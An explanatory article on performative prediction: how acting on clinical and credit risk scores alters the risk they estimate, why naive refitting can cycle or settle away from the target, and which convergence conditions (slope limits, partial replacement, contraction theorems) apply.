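# Risk scores that change the risk they predict: when repeated updating brings true risk to a target level

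## What is a risk score, and how can using it change the risk it predicts?

A risk score is a function that takes recorded facts about a person, called covariates, and estimates the probability of an outcome such as a heart attack, an unplanned hospital stay or a loan default. Statisticians build a score by fitting the relation between covariates and outcomes in data from many people. Hospitals then use the score to decide whom to treat, and banks use it to set loan terms.

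Acting on a risk score changes the probability that the score estimates. If a doctor sees a high score and prescribes a drug that works, the patient's risk falls below the score, as the doctor intended. The problem comes later, when the population has changed and somebody refits the score on recent patients, whose outcomes already include the effect of acting on the old score.

### A year in a general practice

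*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) works through a hypothetical case of this kind for emergency hospital admissions. Researchers have built such a score from English health records, but doctors in England do not commonly use it. In the example, a computer calculates a score for every patient in January from age, the time since the last emergency admission and current medicines. Family doctors receive the scores and have until the start of February to act on them, for instance by cutting a dose. The outcome is whether the patient has an emergency admission between February and November. In December analysts fit a new score to the January covariates and the year's outcomes, and the doctors switch to it the following January.

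A doctor can change a patient's medicines within the month but not the patient's age. Blood pressure and heart function also affect the chance of admission, and a doctor can treat them, but this score leaves them out. The analysts have the January record and the outcome, but no record of what the doctors did in between.

Suppose one drug on the list raises the chance of an emergency admission. The first score is higher for patients who take it, so their doctors stop the drug. By December the records contain many patients who were on the drug in January and stayed out of hospital. A score fitted to these records underestimates the drug's danger, and a doctor who relies on it has less reason to stop the next prescription.

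### Native risk and true risk

Native risk is the probability of the outcome if no score were in use. True risk is the probability of the outcome after people have acted on the score. Before anyone uses a score, the two are equal, and an analyst can estimate both from ordinary records. Once every patient has a score and every doctor acts on it, all new outcomes follow those actions, so the analyst can estimate only true risk.

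Liley and colleagues write this in the notation of causal inference. The first score estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome Y given the covariates X. The second estimates P(Y = 1 | X, do[score]), where "do" indicates that someone calculated the score and distributed it. The score is a function of X, so it adds no information about the patient, but it gives the doctor a number to act on, which creates a second causal path from X to Y. They use the example of the yearly influenza vaccine. High risk leads to widespread vaccination, the following year's figures show low risk, and a naive reader of those figures concludes that vaccination is no longer necessary.

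Native risk is a patient's risk under the care they would receive without the score, including any treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to women at sufficiently high risk, and a score helps to find them. Without the score, doctors would still follow best practice and prescribe aspirin to some women, so native risk reflects the effect of that aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that the data behind the existing pre-eclampsia score may already include women whom doctors had treated on suspicion, but they assume the effect is small.

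Clinical statisticians often want a different quantity, which is the risk for a patient with given covariates if the treatment were fixed in advance, for example if the patient never started it, or started it now and kept to it. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) calls estimating this risk "prediction under interventions". This risk is arguably more useful for a doctor with one patient and one drug, but to estimate it, an analyst has to separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons doctors gave it. Measuring native risk requires only a group of people without scores.

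### The risk function, the response and the epoch

The symbol x stands for a person's covariates and s for the score. The risk function f(x) gives the probability of the outcome for a person whose covariates are x when the outcome is decided. The response g(s, x) gives the person's covariates after others have acted on the score. Native risk is f(x), and true risk is f(g(s, x)). An epoch is the period during which one version of the score is in use, which is a year for the general practice. No score is in use in epoch 0, so analysts fit the first one to data that no score has influenced.

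Liley and colleagues assume that f is the same function before and after the response, so a blood pressure that tablets have lowered to a given level must carry the same risk as one that was always at that level. They acknowledge that this may not be realistic. They also treat g as fixed, so the same score for the same patient always leads to the same action, although real doctors differ in how they respond. They assume that each epoch starts with new people, or with people for whom the effects of the previous year's treatment have worn off.

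In medicine, a higher score usually lowers a patient's true risk because it leads to more treatment. In lending, a higher score can raise the risk. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it estimates that they are likely to default. The higher payments then make default even more likely.

A medical response need not lower everyone's risk. A low score can lead a doctor to accept a higher dose of a risky but useful drug or, because clinics have limited time and money, to give an appointment to somebody else. Liley and colleagues therefore assume that scores mostly redistribute care. The target level, which they call the equivocal risk, is the level of risk at which the doctor leaves care unchanged. It falls between the risk levels of patients who get more care and those of patients who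 get less.

### A running example

In this example, a person has a native risk of 0.6 and their doctors' target level is 0.2. The doctors respond in proportion to the gap between the score and the target, and k is the strength of their response. The example measures risk in log-odds because subtracting k times the gap from the probability itself would give a negative result if k were large enough. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a risk of 0.6 has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.405. Log-odds can be any number and always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. A risk of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the target of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.386.

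The response subtracts k × (score − 0.2) from the log-odds. Let the single covariate x be the person's log-odds, so that

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and g(s, x) = x − k(s − 0.2).

Suppose the first score is exactly right and equals 0.6. With k = 2, the doctors lower the log-odds by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, from 0.405 to −0.395. This corresponds to a true risk of about 0.40, which is a third lower than before but still twice the target.

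Other scores for the same person, with the same k, would have led to other true risks:

| Score | Change in log-odds | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.31 |
| 1 | −1.6 | 0.23 |

If the score equals the target of 0.2, the person's true risk stays at 0.60, because doctors do nothing when they believe a patient is already at the target. At this response strength, no score can bring the person's risk to 0.2 in one round. Even a score of 1, which predicts that the outcome is certain, leaves a true risk of 0.23. With a stronger response, k at about 4.5, the correct score of 0.6 leads to a true risk of 0.2. With k = 5, the doctors overshoot and the risk falls to 0.17.

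### Fixed points, monotone responses and contractions

The rule that turns one score into the next determines what happens over many epochs, and three ideas from mathematics describe such rules. A fixed point is a value that a rule returns unchanged. For example, the rule "replace s by 1 − s" has a fixed point at 0.5. Applying a rule repeatedly does not always lead to its fixed point. Starting from 0.6, this rule alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

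A response is monotone if raising the score always moves true risk in the same direction. For example, if true risk is 0.9 − 0.5s, it falls as the score s rises: scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 lead to risks of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The table above has the same property. A response might not be monotone if, for instance, doctors treat patients with middling scores intensively but judge those with the highest scores to be beyond help.

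A contraction is a rule that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a constant factor. For example, "replace s by 0.1 + 0.5s" halves every distance. Starting from 0.6, it gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, approaching its only fixed point, 0.2. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, every contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly leads to it from any start. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies rules of this linear form, in which the average outcome is a part that does not depend on the prediction plus a coefficient β times the prediction. Such a rule is a contraction when β lies strictly between −1 and 1. The rule "replace s by 1 − s" is not a contraction because its β is −1, just outside this range.

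### Can a published forecast come true?

Economists debated this kind of feedback long before anyone refitted a clinical score. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast, once published with authority, would cause activity that made it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a published forecast could still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate the argument with a graph in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets. The graph is a square with the published prediction on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis. Predictions that come true lie on the diagonal, and any continuous line from the left edge of the square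 to the right edge must meet it. So if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction and stays between 0 and 1, at least one prediction comes true after publication. In the running example, it is a score of about 0.47, which leads to a true risk of about 0.47.

The proof shows that such a forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole relation between prediction and outcome, including how far people believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. A correct forecast may also not exist if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose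 that doctors treat only patients with scores above 0.5, and that treatment cuts a risk of 0.6 to 0.3. Every score above 0.5 then leads to a risk of 0.3 and every other score to a risk of 0.6, so no score matches the risk it leads to.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes much of this difficulty by letting the predictor randomise. In the threshold case, the predictor can give a score just above 0.5 a third of the time and just below 0.5 otherwise. The score and the resulting risk then both average 0.5. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find predictors that are accurate in this averaged sense, using only observed outcomes and without assuming continuity. Perdomo also warns that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

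### Settling, and settling at the target

A doctor who uses a risk score wants the patient's risk to be acceptable, even if that makes the forecast wrong. Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the score settles, whether true risk settles, and whether true risk settles at the target level. If a hospital never updates its score, the score is settled by definition, but true risk still moves as the population changes. Under the threshold rule, a score that moves between 0.6 and 0.8 from year to year never settles, but true risk stays at 0.3 because the treatment is the same each time.

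Even when both settle, they may settle at the wrong level. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient with a 50% risk of cardiovascular disease if untreated and 10% if treated, whose doctors give treatment in proportion to the score. A score of 30%, for example, can then be stable, because it leads doctors to give a milder treatment than the untreated risk would justify, and that treatment leaves the patient's risk at 30%. In the running example, acting on a score of 0.47 leaves the person's risk at 0.47, more than twice the target.

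## What happens when a score is refitted on people it has already influenced?

The general practice replaces its score every January with one fitted to the previous year's outcomes. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating, because the analysts treat those outcomes as if nobody had acted on the old score. Naive updating does no harm if nobody acts on the score. For example, if surgeons use EuroSCORE II, a score for the risk of heart surgery, only to tell patients their chances, refitting it on recent patients brings it up to date.

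Refitting can undo the doctors' response even when that response works perfectly. In the running example, a response strength k of 4.48 lowers the person's native risk of 0.6 to exactly the target of 0.2, and the December refit gives a score of 0.2. In January, a patient with the same record therefore seems to be at the target already, so the doctors leave the usual care unchanged and the patient's risk stays at 0.6. The next refit gives 0.6 again, and the score alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 for as long as the updating continues.

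### From one score to the next

Liley and colleagues divide covariates into three kinds: fixed ones such as age (a), changeable ones such as medicines (m), and unobserved ones such as blood pressure (u). Doctors may treat the unobserved ones even though the score leaves them out.

Each epoch starts afresh with people from the same population, and f and g stay the same from year to year. The analysts use only the latest year's records. The score is an oracle, meaning it equals the probability it estimates, with no sampling error. Real scores are never this accurate, but the assumption means that any instability must come from the updating itself.

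With no score in use, the analysts estimate native risk:

s₀ = E[f(a, m, u)].

Here E is the average over the unobserved covariates of people who share the same record (a, m). In the next epoch the doctors act on s₀. They change m to g(s₀, m) and u to g(s₀, u), where each covariate has its own response, and the analysts fit

s₁ = E[f(a, g(s₀, m), g(s₀, u))].

The same step repeats every year, so the whole process comes down to one rule:

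new score = h(old score), where h(s) = E[f(a, g(s, m), g(s, u))].

The function h gives the true risk after someone acts on a score of s. Each new score is therefore the true risk of the year just ended. Every record has its own h, and one can follow each separately.

If higher scores bring stronger help, h is decreasing. To show this, Liley and colleagues code every covariate so that a larger value means more risk, and assume that a higher score leads doctors to push the covariates lower. By the chain rule, the slope of h is

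h′(s) = E[Σ (∂gᵢ/∂s) × (∂f/∂xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all the changeable and unobserved covariates. Each ∂gᵢ/∂s is negative, because a higher score lowers the covariate. Each ∂f/∂xᵢ is positive, because a higher covariate raises the risk. Every term in the sum is then negative, and so is the slope. The argument fails for a response that is not monotone, because h then rises over part of its range.

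### One fixed point or a two-value cycle

The graph argument for published forecasts shows that a continuous h has at least one fixed point. If h is also decreasing, it has only one, because h(s) − s falls as s rises and so equals 0 at a single score, s*.

A score above s* leads to a true risk below s*, and vice versa, so successive scores jump from one side of s* to the other. Whether the jumps shrink to zero depends on every second score. Applying h once reverses the order of two scores, and applying it again restores the order, so h(h(s)) is an increasing function. If s₂ is lower than s₀, applying h twice to both shows that s₄ is lower than s₂, s₆ is lower than s₄, and so on. If s₂ is higher than s₀, the even-numbered scores rise in the same way.

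The even-numbered scores and the odd-numbered scores each move in only one direction and stay between 0 and 1, so each sequence converges. If the two limits are equal, the score settles at s*. If they differ, h maps each limit to the other, and the score approaches a cycle between those two values. Longer cycles and chaos are impossible. Enciso uses the same argument in *A dichotomy for a class of cyclic delay systems* for biochemical networks in which a substance suppresses its own production.

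### How steep can the response be?

Close to s*, h is nearly a straight line, so each update roughly multiplies the score's difference from s* by the slope h′(s*). A slope of −0.5 halves the difference and a slope of −1.8 nearly doubles it, and in both cases the score moves to the other side of s*. Scores that start near s* converge to it if h′(s*) is between −1 and 0. If the slope is below −1, scores that start anywhere other than s* never settle there and end up alternating between two values.

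Analysts cannot check this slope without knowing s*, so Liley and colleagues also give a condition that looks at the doctors and the disease separately. For the changeable covariates, let G_m bound how fast care changes with the score, and let F_m bound how fast risk changes with those covariates. Each is the square root of a sum of squared rates, one for each covariate. G_u and F_u are the corresponding bounds for the unobserved covariates, averaged over people. The score settles if

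G_m × F_m + G_u × F_u < 1.

The left-hand side is at least |h′(s)| by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the condition makes h a contraction. The condition has to hold throughout some interval that the scores enter and that h maps into itself. In the running example, care changes by k for each unit of score and the logistic curve f is never steeper than 1/4, so the condition guarantees convergence over the whole range of scores for any k below 4. The slope of h at the fixed point reaches −1 at a k of about 4.18.

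Because the condition depends on products, even mild interventions can cause a cycle if the risk is very sensitive to them. In one example from Liley and colleagues, doctors can never lower the covariate by more than 0.69, but the log-odds of the outcome change eight times as fast as the covariate. A native risk of 0.5 falls to 0.04 in the first year, and later scores never converge.

A shallow slope at s* does not guarantee convergence from every starting score either. In a step-function example adapted from Enciso, a score below 0.3 leads to a true risk of 0.8, a score from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to 0.5, and a higher score leads to 0.2. The fixed point is 0.5, and the slope there is 0, the most favourable value for convergence. Yet a person with a native risk of 0.8 gets scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on forever. Smoothing the corners of the steps does not remove the cycle.

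*Dichotomy results for delay differential equations with negative Schwarzian* (Liz and Röst, 2008) gives a test that excludes such cases. The Schwarzian derivative of h is h‴/h′ − (3/2)(h″/h′)². If h is decreasing and its Schwarzian derivative is negative everywhere, then, depending on the slope at s*, either all scores converge to s* or all scores except s* itself approach the same two-value cycle. In the running example the Schwarzian derivative is −k²/2, which is always negative, so the test applies.

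It also corrects a detail in the theorem of Liley and colleagues, which says the scores never converge when the slope is exactly −1. Their proof treats the fixed point as unstable at that slope, but the straight-line approximation leaves the distance from s* unchanged, so convergence depends on the curvature of h. Liz and Röst prove that the scores do converge at −1 if the Schwarzian derivative is negative. The correction matters little in practice because convergence is so slow. In the running example with k at about 4.18, the score is still about 0.06 from its limit after a hundred annual updates, and getting within 0.01 takes more than three thousand.

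### The running example over seven years

For the person with a native risk of 0.6, the rule is h(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with x = 0.405 − k(s − 0.2). The table gives the score in use each year. Under naive updating, each year's true risk becomes the next year's score. The last column shows a milder scheme in which doctors use the average of the old score and the newly fitted one.

| Year | k = 2, full replacement | k = 8, full replacement | k = 8, half replacement |
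|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

With k = 2, the slope at the fixed point is about −0.5, and the score settles near 0.47. With k = 8, the fixed point is 0.34, but the slope there is about −1.8, and the score swings between about 0.01 and 0.88. When the score is 0.01, it is below the target, so doctors move care to other patients and this person's risk rises to 0.88, which is higher than the native risk of 0.6 they would have with no score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence outcomes, lists oscillation under repeated retraining and underestimated risk after successful treatment as hazards of such models.

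Even with the same doctors, the score can settle for people with some records and cycle for people with others, and an average over all patients could hide this. With k = 5, the score ends in a cycle for the person with a native risk of 0.6 but settles at about 0.13 for someone with a native risk of 0.1. Liley and colleagues map the same effect in a simulated population, where refitting converges for some combinations of covariates and diverges for others.

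Analysts can estimate a score's long-run behaviour without waiting years. Hardt shows that if h is a straight line, three successive scores are enough to calculate its slope and fixed point. The slope is the second change in the score divided by the first. With k = 2, the first three scores are 0.600, 0.403 and 0.500, which give a slope of −0.49 and a fixed point of 0.468, correct to three decimals even though h is slightly curved. With k = 8, h is more curved, and the same calculation gives a fixed point of 0.38 instead of 0.34. The estimated slope of −1.4 still correctly indicates instability.

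### Why the score settles away from the target

A score equal to the target leaves a person's risk at its native level, so h(target) = native risk. The target can therefore be a fixed point only for people whose native risk already equals it. For everyone else, naive updating cannot settle at the target, no matter how accurate the score is or how skilled the doctors are.

Suppose a person's native risk is above the target. A score at the target would leave their true risk above it, so the fixed point must be higher than the target. A score equal to their native risk would prompt some help, which would lower their true risk, so the fixed point must be lower than native risk. Once the score settles, the person's true risk is therefore between the target and their native risk. By the same reasoning in reverse, the risk of people who start below the target rises part of the way towards it.

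Engineers call this gap the steady-state error of proportional control. A heater under proportional control produces heat in proportion to how far the room is below the desired temperature. On a cold day the room constantly loses heat. If it reached the desired temperature, the heater would switch off and the room would cool. The room therefore settles below the desired temperature, where the heater's output matches the heat loss. Native risk is like the cold weather. The person needs help every year, but under naive updating they get it only while the score is above the target.

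A stronger response shrinks the gap but makes the score less stable. A small change to the running example shows exactly how much the two conflict. Suppose that the doctors compare the score with the target in log-odds, and lower the person's log-odds by b times the difference. Hardt shows that refitting then follows a straight-line rule in log-odds, which here has a slope of −b, so the score settles only if b is below 1. Let D₀ be the gap between native risk and the target in log-odds, and D the gap that remains once the score has settled. The remaining gap is the original gap minus the correction, so D = D₀ − bD, which gives

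D = D₀/(1 + b).

Since b must be below 1, more than half the gap always remains. For a native risk of 0.6 and a target of 0.2, the original gap is 1.79 in log-odds, and any score that settles leaves true risk above 0.38.

Besides missing the target, a settled score may make poor use of the available care. Liley and colleagues consider two equally common kinds of patient, with native risks of 0.27 and 0.73. Care costs more the further it lowers a patient's covariate. When naive updating settles, the average risk is 0.428. If doctors instead spend the same total on the high-risk patients alone, the average falls to 0.423. The difference is small, but it shows that a score can predict its own effect perfectly and still waste some of the budget.

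### Replacing only part of the score

The half replacement in the table is one case of a general scheme. Let α be the share of the score that the analysts replace each year:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × h(old score).

Keeping part of the old score reduces the overshoot. The slope of the combined rule at the fixed point is 1 − α + αh′(s*), so nearby scores converge as long as the size of h′(s*) is below (2 − α)/α. This limit is 1 for full replacement (α = 1), as before, but rises to 3 when half the score is replaced (α = 1/2) and 19 when a tenth is replaced (α = 1/10). With k = 8 and α = 1/2, the slope of the combined rule stays between −0.5 and 0.5 at every score, so the rule is a contraction and the score converges from any starting value.

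Partial replacement does not move the fixed point, because when the old and new scores are equal, the formula reduces to s = h(s) for any α. The score in the last column of the table therefore settles at 0.34, the same point that full replacement with k = 8 repeatedly overshoots. Replacing a smaller share lets doctors respond more strongly without causing a cycle, and a stronger response leaves a smaller gap. In the log-odds version, the remaining gap is always more than α/2 of the original, so half replacement could reduce it to just over a quarter, but only if doctors treated far more intensively.

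Economists have long studied the same partial adjustment in the cobweb model, in which farmers choose how much to plant before they know the price. *Inverse limits and statistical properties for chaotic implicitly defined economic models* (Mihailescu, 2011) describes a version in which farmers move only part of the way each year towards the output that would maximise profit. This version is chaotic for some parameter values. A mixture of the old score and a decreasing h need not be decreasing, so the proof that only a fixed point or a two-value cycle is possible no longer applies. Partial replacement makes instability less likely, but if the response is strong enough to cause instability anyway, the scores may behave less predictably than under full replacement.

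Analysts could also pool data from several rounds instead of averaging the scores. Liley and colleagues left the effect of this as an open problem. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) answers part of it for general models. It proves that refitting on an equal mixture of the last two rounds' data can guarantee convergence when a measure of feedback strength is as high as 1.15, whereas refitting on the latest round alone can fail above 1. In a simulation with credit records, using two rounds instead of one nearly halved the early shifts in the model's loss caused by each new deployment. Using more rounds helped further, but with diminishing gains, and took more memory and computing time. Pooling can only settle at the same points as ordinary refitting, so it does not remove the gap either.

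Shrinking the score is riskier than partial replacement because it moves the fixed point. Statisticians often add a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that the penalty can also dampen the feedback. With squared-error loss and a penalty of δ, each new score is the observed risk divided by 1 + δ, and the slope shrinks by the same factor. With k = 8 and δ = 2 in the running example, the score settles at 0.2. The doctors believe that the patient is at the target and do nothing, which leaves the patient's true risk at 0.6.

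### When a better model looks worse

So far every score has been an oracle. In practice the first score is often crude, and analysts hope to replace it with a better model. Liley and colleagues built a simulation to show that naive updating can make the better model look worse than the crude one. Each person has one fixed and one changeable covariate, and the log-odds of the outcome are their sum. The crude model splits people into two groups by whether that sum is above zero, and gives everyone in a group the group's average risk. The better model is a logistic regression, which has the same form as the true risk function. The analysts fit each model to 100 people, and the error is the average absolute difference between the score and the risk it estimates.

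With no interventions, the crude model has an error of 0.124 and the logistic regression an error of 0.056. But if doctors act on the crude score and analysts then fit the logistic regression to the resulting outcomes, the regression's error is 0.197. Anyone who compared this with the crude model's 0.124 would conclude that the update had made things worse.

The crude score causes the problem. In one simulated sample, it gives 0.73 to everybody above the dividing line and 0.20 to everybody below it. Doctors reduce the covariate by 1.4 for people with the high score and let it rise by 1.8 for people with the low one. Of two people close to the line, both with a native risk of about 0.5, the one just above it ends up with a true risk of about 0.20 and the one just below it with about 0.86. Logistic regression was the right model before the doctors acted, but it can fit only a smooth curve that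 steadily rises or falls, so it cannot reproduce a sudden drop in the middle of a rising curve.

The new score looks even worse when tested against native risk, with an error of 0.215. Liley and colleagues warn that the people in charge may then keep the crude score and reject the better model. They recommend fitting both models to data from the same epoch before comparing them, which helps to show whether a model is poor or only looks poor because of the interventions.

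## When does retraining settle down in general?

The slope condition concerns one score for one kind of record, but most real models do not keep a separate score for each kind. A logistic regression has one weight for age, one for each medicine and so on, so changing one weight changes many people's scores at once. People may also change their own records, for example when a loan applicant closes a credit line to look safer. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a framework that covers both cases, and most later research on retraining builds on it.

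### From models to populations

In this framework, θ stands for all of a model's parameters, such as the weights, and a data point z is one person's covariates and outcome. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the population's data when the model θ is in use. The map can include any kind of reaction to the model, from doctors treating patients to applicants gaming their scores, and the analysts do not have to know the map. It does not change over time or depend on which models were used earlier, so a given model always produces the same distribution.

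The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point, for instance by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Researchers in machine learning call the average loss "risk", and so they call refitting "repeated risk minimization":

new θ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(old θ).

This is a general form of naive updating. The "risk" in its name is the model's average error, not any person's chance of the outcome.

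A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so refitting leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data its own use would produce. An optimal model therefore never has a higher loss than a stable one, but it is harder to find. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that analysts can check whether a model is stable by using it, refitting it on the resulting data and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model, each on the population that its own use would produce.

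### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark x, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability 1/2 + mx + εθx. Here m is the bias the coin has anyway, and ε is the strength of the feedback. The model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θx, and the loss is the squared difference between this and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Analysts who refit the model while θ is in use get

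new θ = m + εθ,

and the value that this rule leaves unchanged is m/(1 − ε).

The optimal θ has the lowest loss on the coins that result from using it. This loss is the variance of the coin, 1/4 − (m + εθ)², plus the squared error of the predicted probability, (m + εθ − θ)². The sum is 1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = m/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the results for m = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, for a coin marked +1.

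| Model | θ | Predicted probability | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with no model in use | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.14 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.2250 |

The stable model predicts the probability exactly. The optimal model overstates it by 7.5 percentage points but has a lower loss, because overstating the probability makes the coin more biased, and the outcome of a more biased coin is easier to predict.

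A negative ε corresponds to medicine, where a higher score lowers risk. With ε = −0.3, the stable model predicts 0.577 for a coin marked +1, which matches the true probability. The optimal model, which has the lowest loss, predicts 0.563, and the true probability is then 0.581. If heads meant a hospital admission, the optimal model would leave patients marked +1 at slightly higher risk than the stable model would.

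### Three conditions for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough compared with the shape of the loss. They describe this with three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** bounds how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two populations is the earth mover's distance W₁, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points of one population to turn it into the other. The condition is W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters.
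- **Strong convexity (γ)** means that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. The average loss then has a single lowest point, and its gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from there.
- **Joint smoothness (B)** means that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most B when either the parameters or the data point moves by one unit.

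Under these conditions, retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εB/γ. To see why, suppose we put two models, θ and θ′, into use separately and refit on each resulting population, which gives models G and G′.

1. To turn the population of θ′ into the population of θ, one has to move the data points by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average.
2. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most B. At any given model, the average gradients on the two populations therefore differ by at most εB‖θ − θ′‖.
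3. G′ is the best fit to the population of θ′, so its average gradient there is zero. On the population of θ, its gradient is at most εB‖θ − θ′‖.
4. G is the best fit to the population of θ. By strong convexity, the gradient at G′ on this population is at least γ‖G − G′‖.

The last two steps give γ‖G − G′‖ ≤ εB‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the result. (If the parameters are bounded and the best fit lies on the boundary, the gradient there may not be zero, so the full proof uses an inequality.) When εB/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. If εB/γ is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance to the stable model more than a thousandfold.

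### What goes wrong without each condition

For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the other two hold but retraining fails to converge. Each example has one parameter and an outcome y that the model fully determines.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. Let the loss be Byθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ, where B and ε are positive. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best fit is θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and the next best fit is θ = 1. The model keeps alternating between −1 and 1 unless it starts at exactly 0. This happens because the loss is a straight line in θ, so even a tiny change in the data can move its lowest point from one end of the range to the other.

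The example without joint smoothness uses a loss with a kink, C × max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², with C large. The outcome is again εθ. The first term is smallest when yθ is −1 or less, and the second keeps θ as close to 1 as that allows. If θ starts at 2, the outcome is 2ε and the refit gives θ = −1/(2ε). The outcome is then −1/2, and the next refit returns θ to 2.

When the sensitivity is too high, the parameters can grow without bound. With squared loss, B equals γ, so the limit on ε is 1. If the outcome is 1 + εθ, each refit replaces θ with 1 + εθ. When ε = 1, every refit adds 1 to θ, and no stable model exists. When ε is above 1, a stable value exists at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining from any other starting value moves θ away from it.

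Despite these examples, retraining may still converge for a particular population when one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. A population may also converge faster than the theorem guarantees. But Khorsandi and colleagues prove that some populations converge exactly as slowly as the theorem allows, so nobody can improve the general rate without further assumptions.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that strong convexity also keeps stable and optimal models within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When feedback is weak, the stable model is therefore close to the optimal one. Even then, the optimal model can be difficult to find directly, because a model's loss on the population it produces can curve downwards where the ordinary loss curves upwards.

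### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation with data on 18,357 people from a credit-scoring competition on the website Kaggle. About 45% of these people had defaulted, and the data included ten covariates for each person. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The bank fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex. Each applicant then lowered their score by shifting each of the three covariates by ε times its weight, but this did not change whether they defaulted.

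Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two covariates, retraining ended close to the optimal model at a low ε and oscillated at a high one. Perdomo and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which moves the parameters one step down the gradient after each deployment instead of refitting the model fully. This method converged more slowly, and also only when ε was small.

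In these results, retraining converged for values of ε well above those the theorem covers. With the penalty used, γ was about 0.054 and B was at least 2, so the theorem applies only when ε is below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. None met the corresponding condition for the gradient method, which still converged for some of them.

The simulation gives limited evidence about real banks, because Perdomo and colleagues chose how applicants react. They also treated the dataset as the whole population, which removes sampling error. Since the applicants only make themselves look safer, the simulation leaves out the effect of a high interest rate on default.

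### Parameters and a single person's risk

The slope condition and the contraction theorem both limit how strongly people react, and for a single record with squared loss they require the same thing. The model then has one parameter, the score s, and refitting replaces it with the true risk h(s). The sensitivity is the maximum steepness of h, and B/γ is 1, so the theorem requires the steepness of h to be below 1 everywhere. In the running example, this again means k below 4.

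The conditions differ for a model with shared weights. The theorem limits how far the whole set of parameters moves, and a strong reaction by one group of patients can change another group's scores. The theorem's three numbers also depend on how the analysts scale the covariates, such as whether they record age in years or months, while the slope of h does not. The slope argument can exclude everything except a fixed point and a two-value cycle because it takes into account whether responses raise or lower risk, which the theorem does not.

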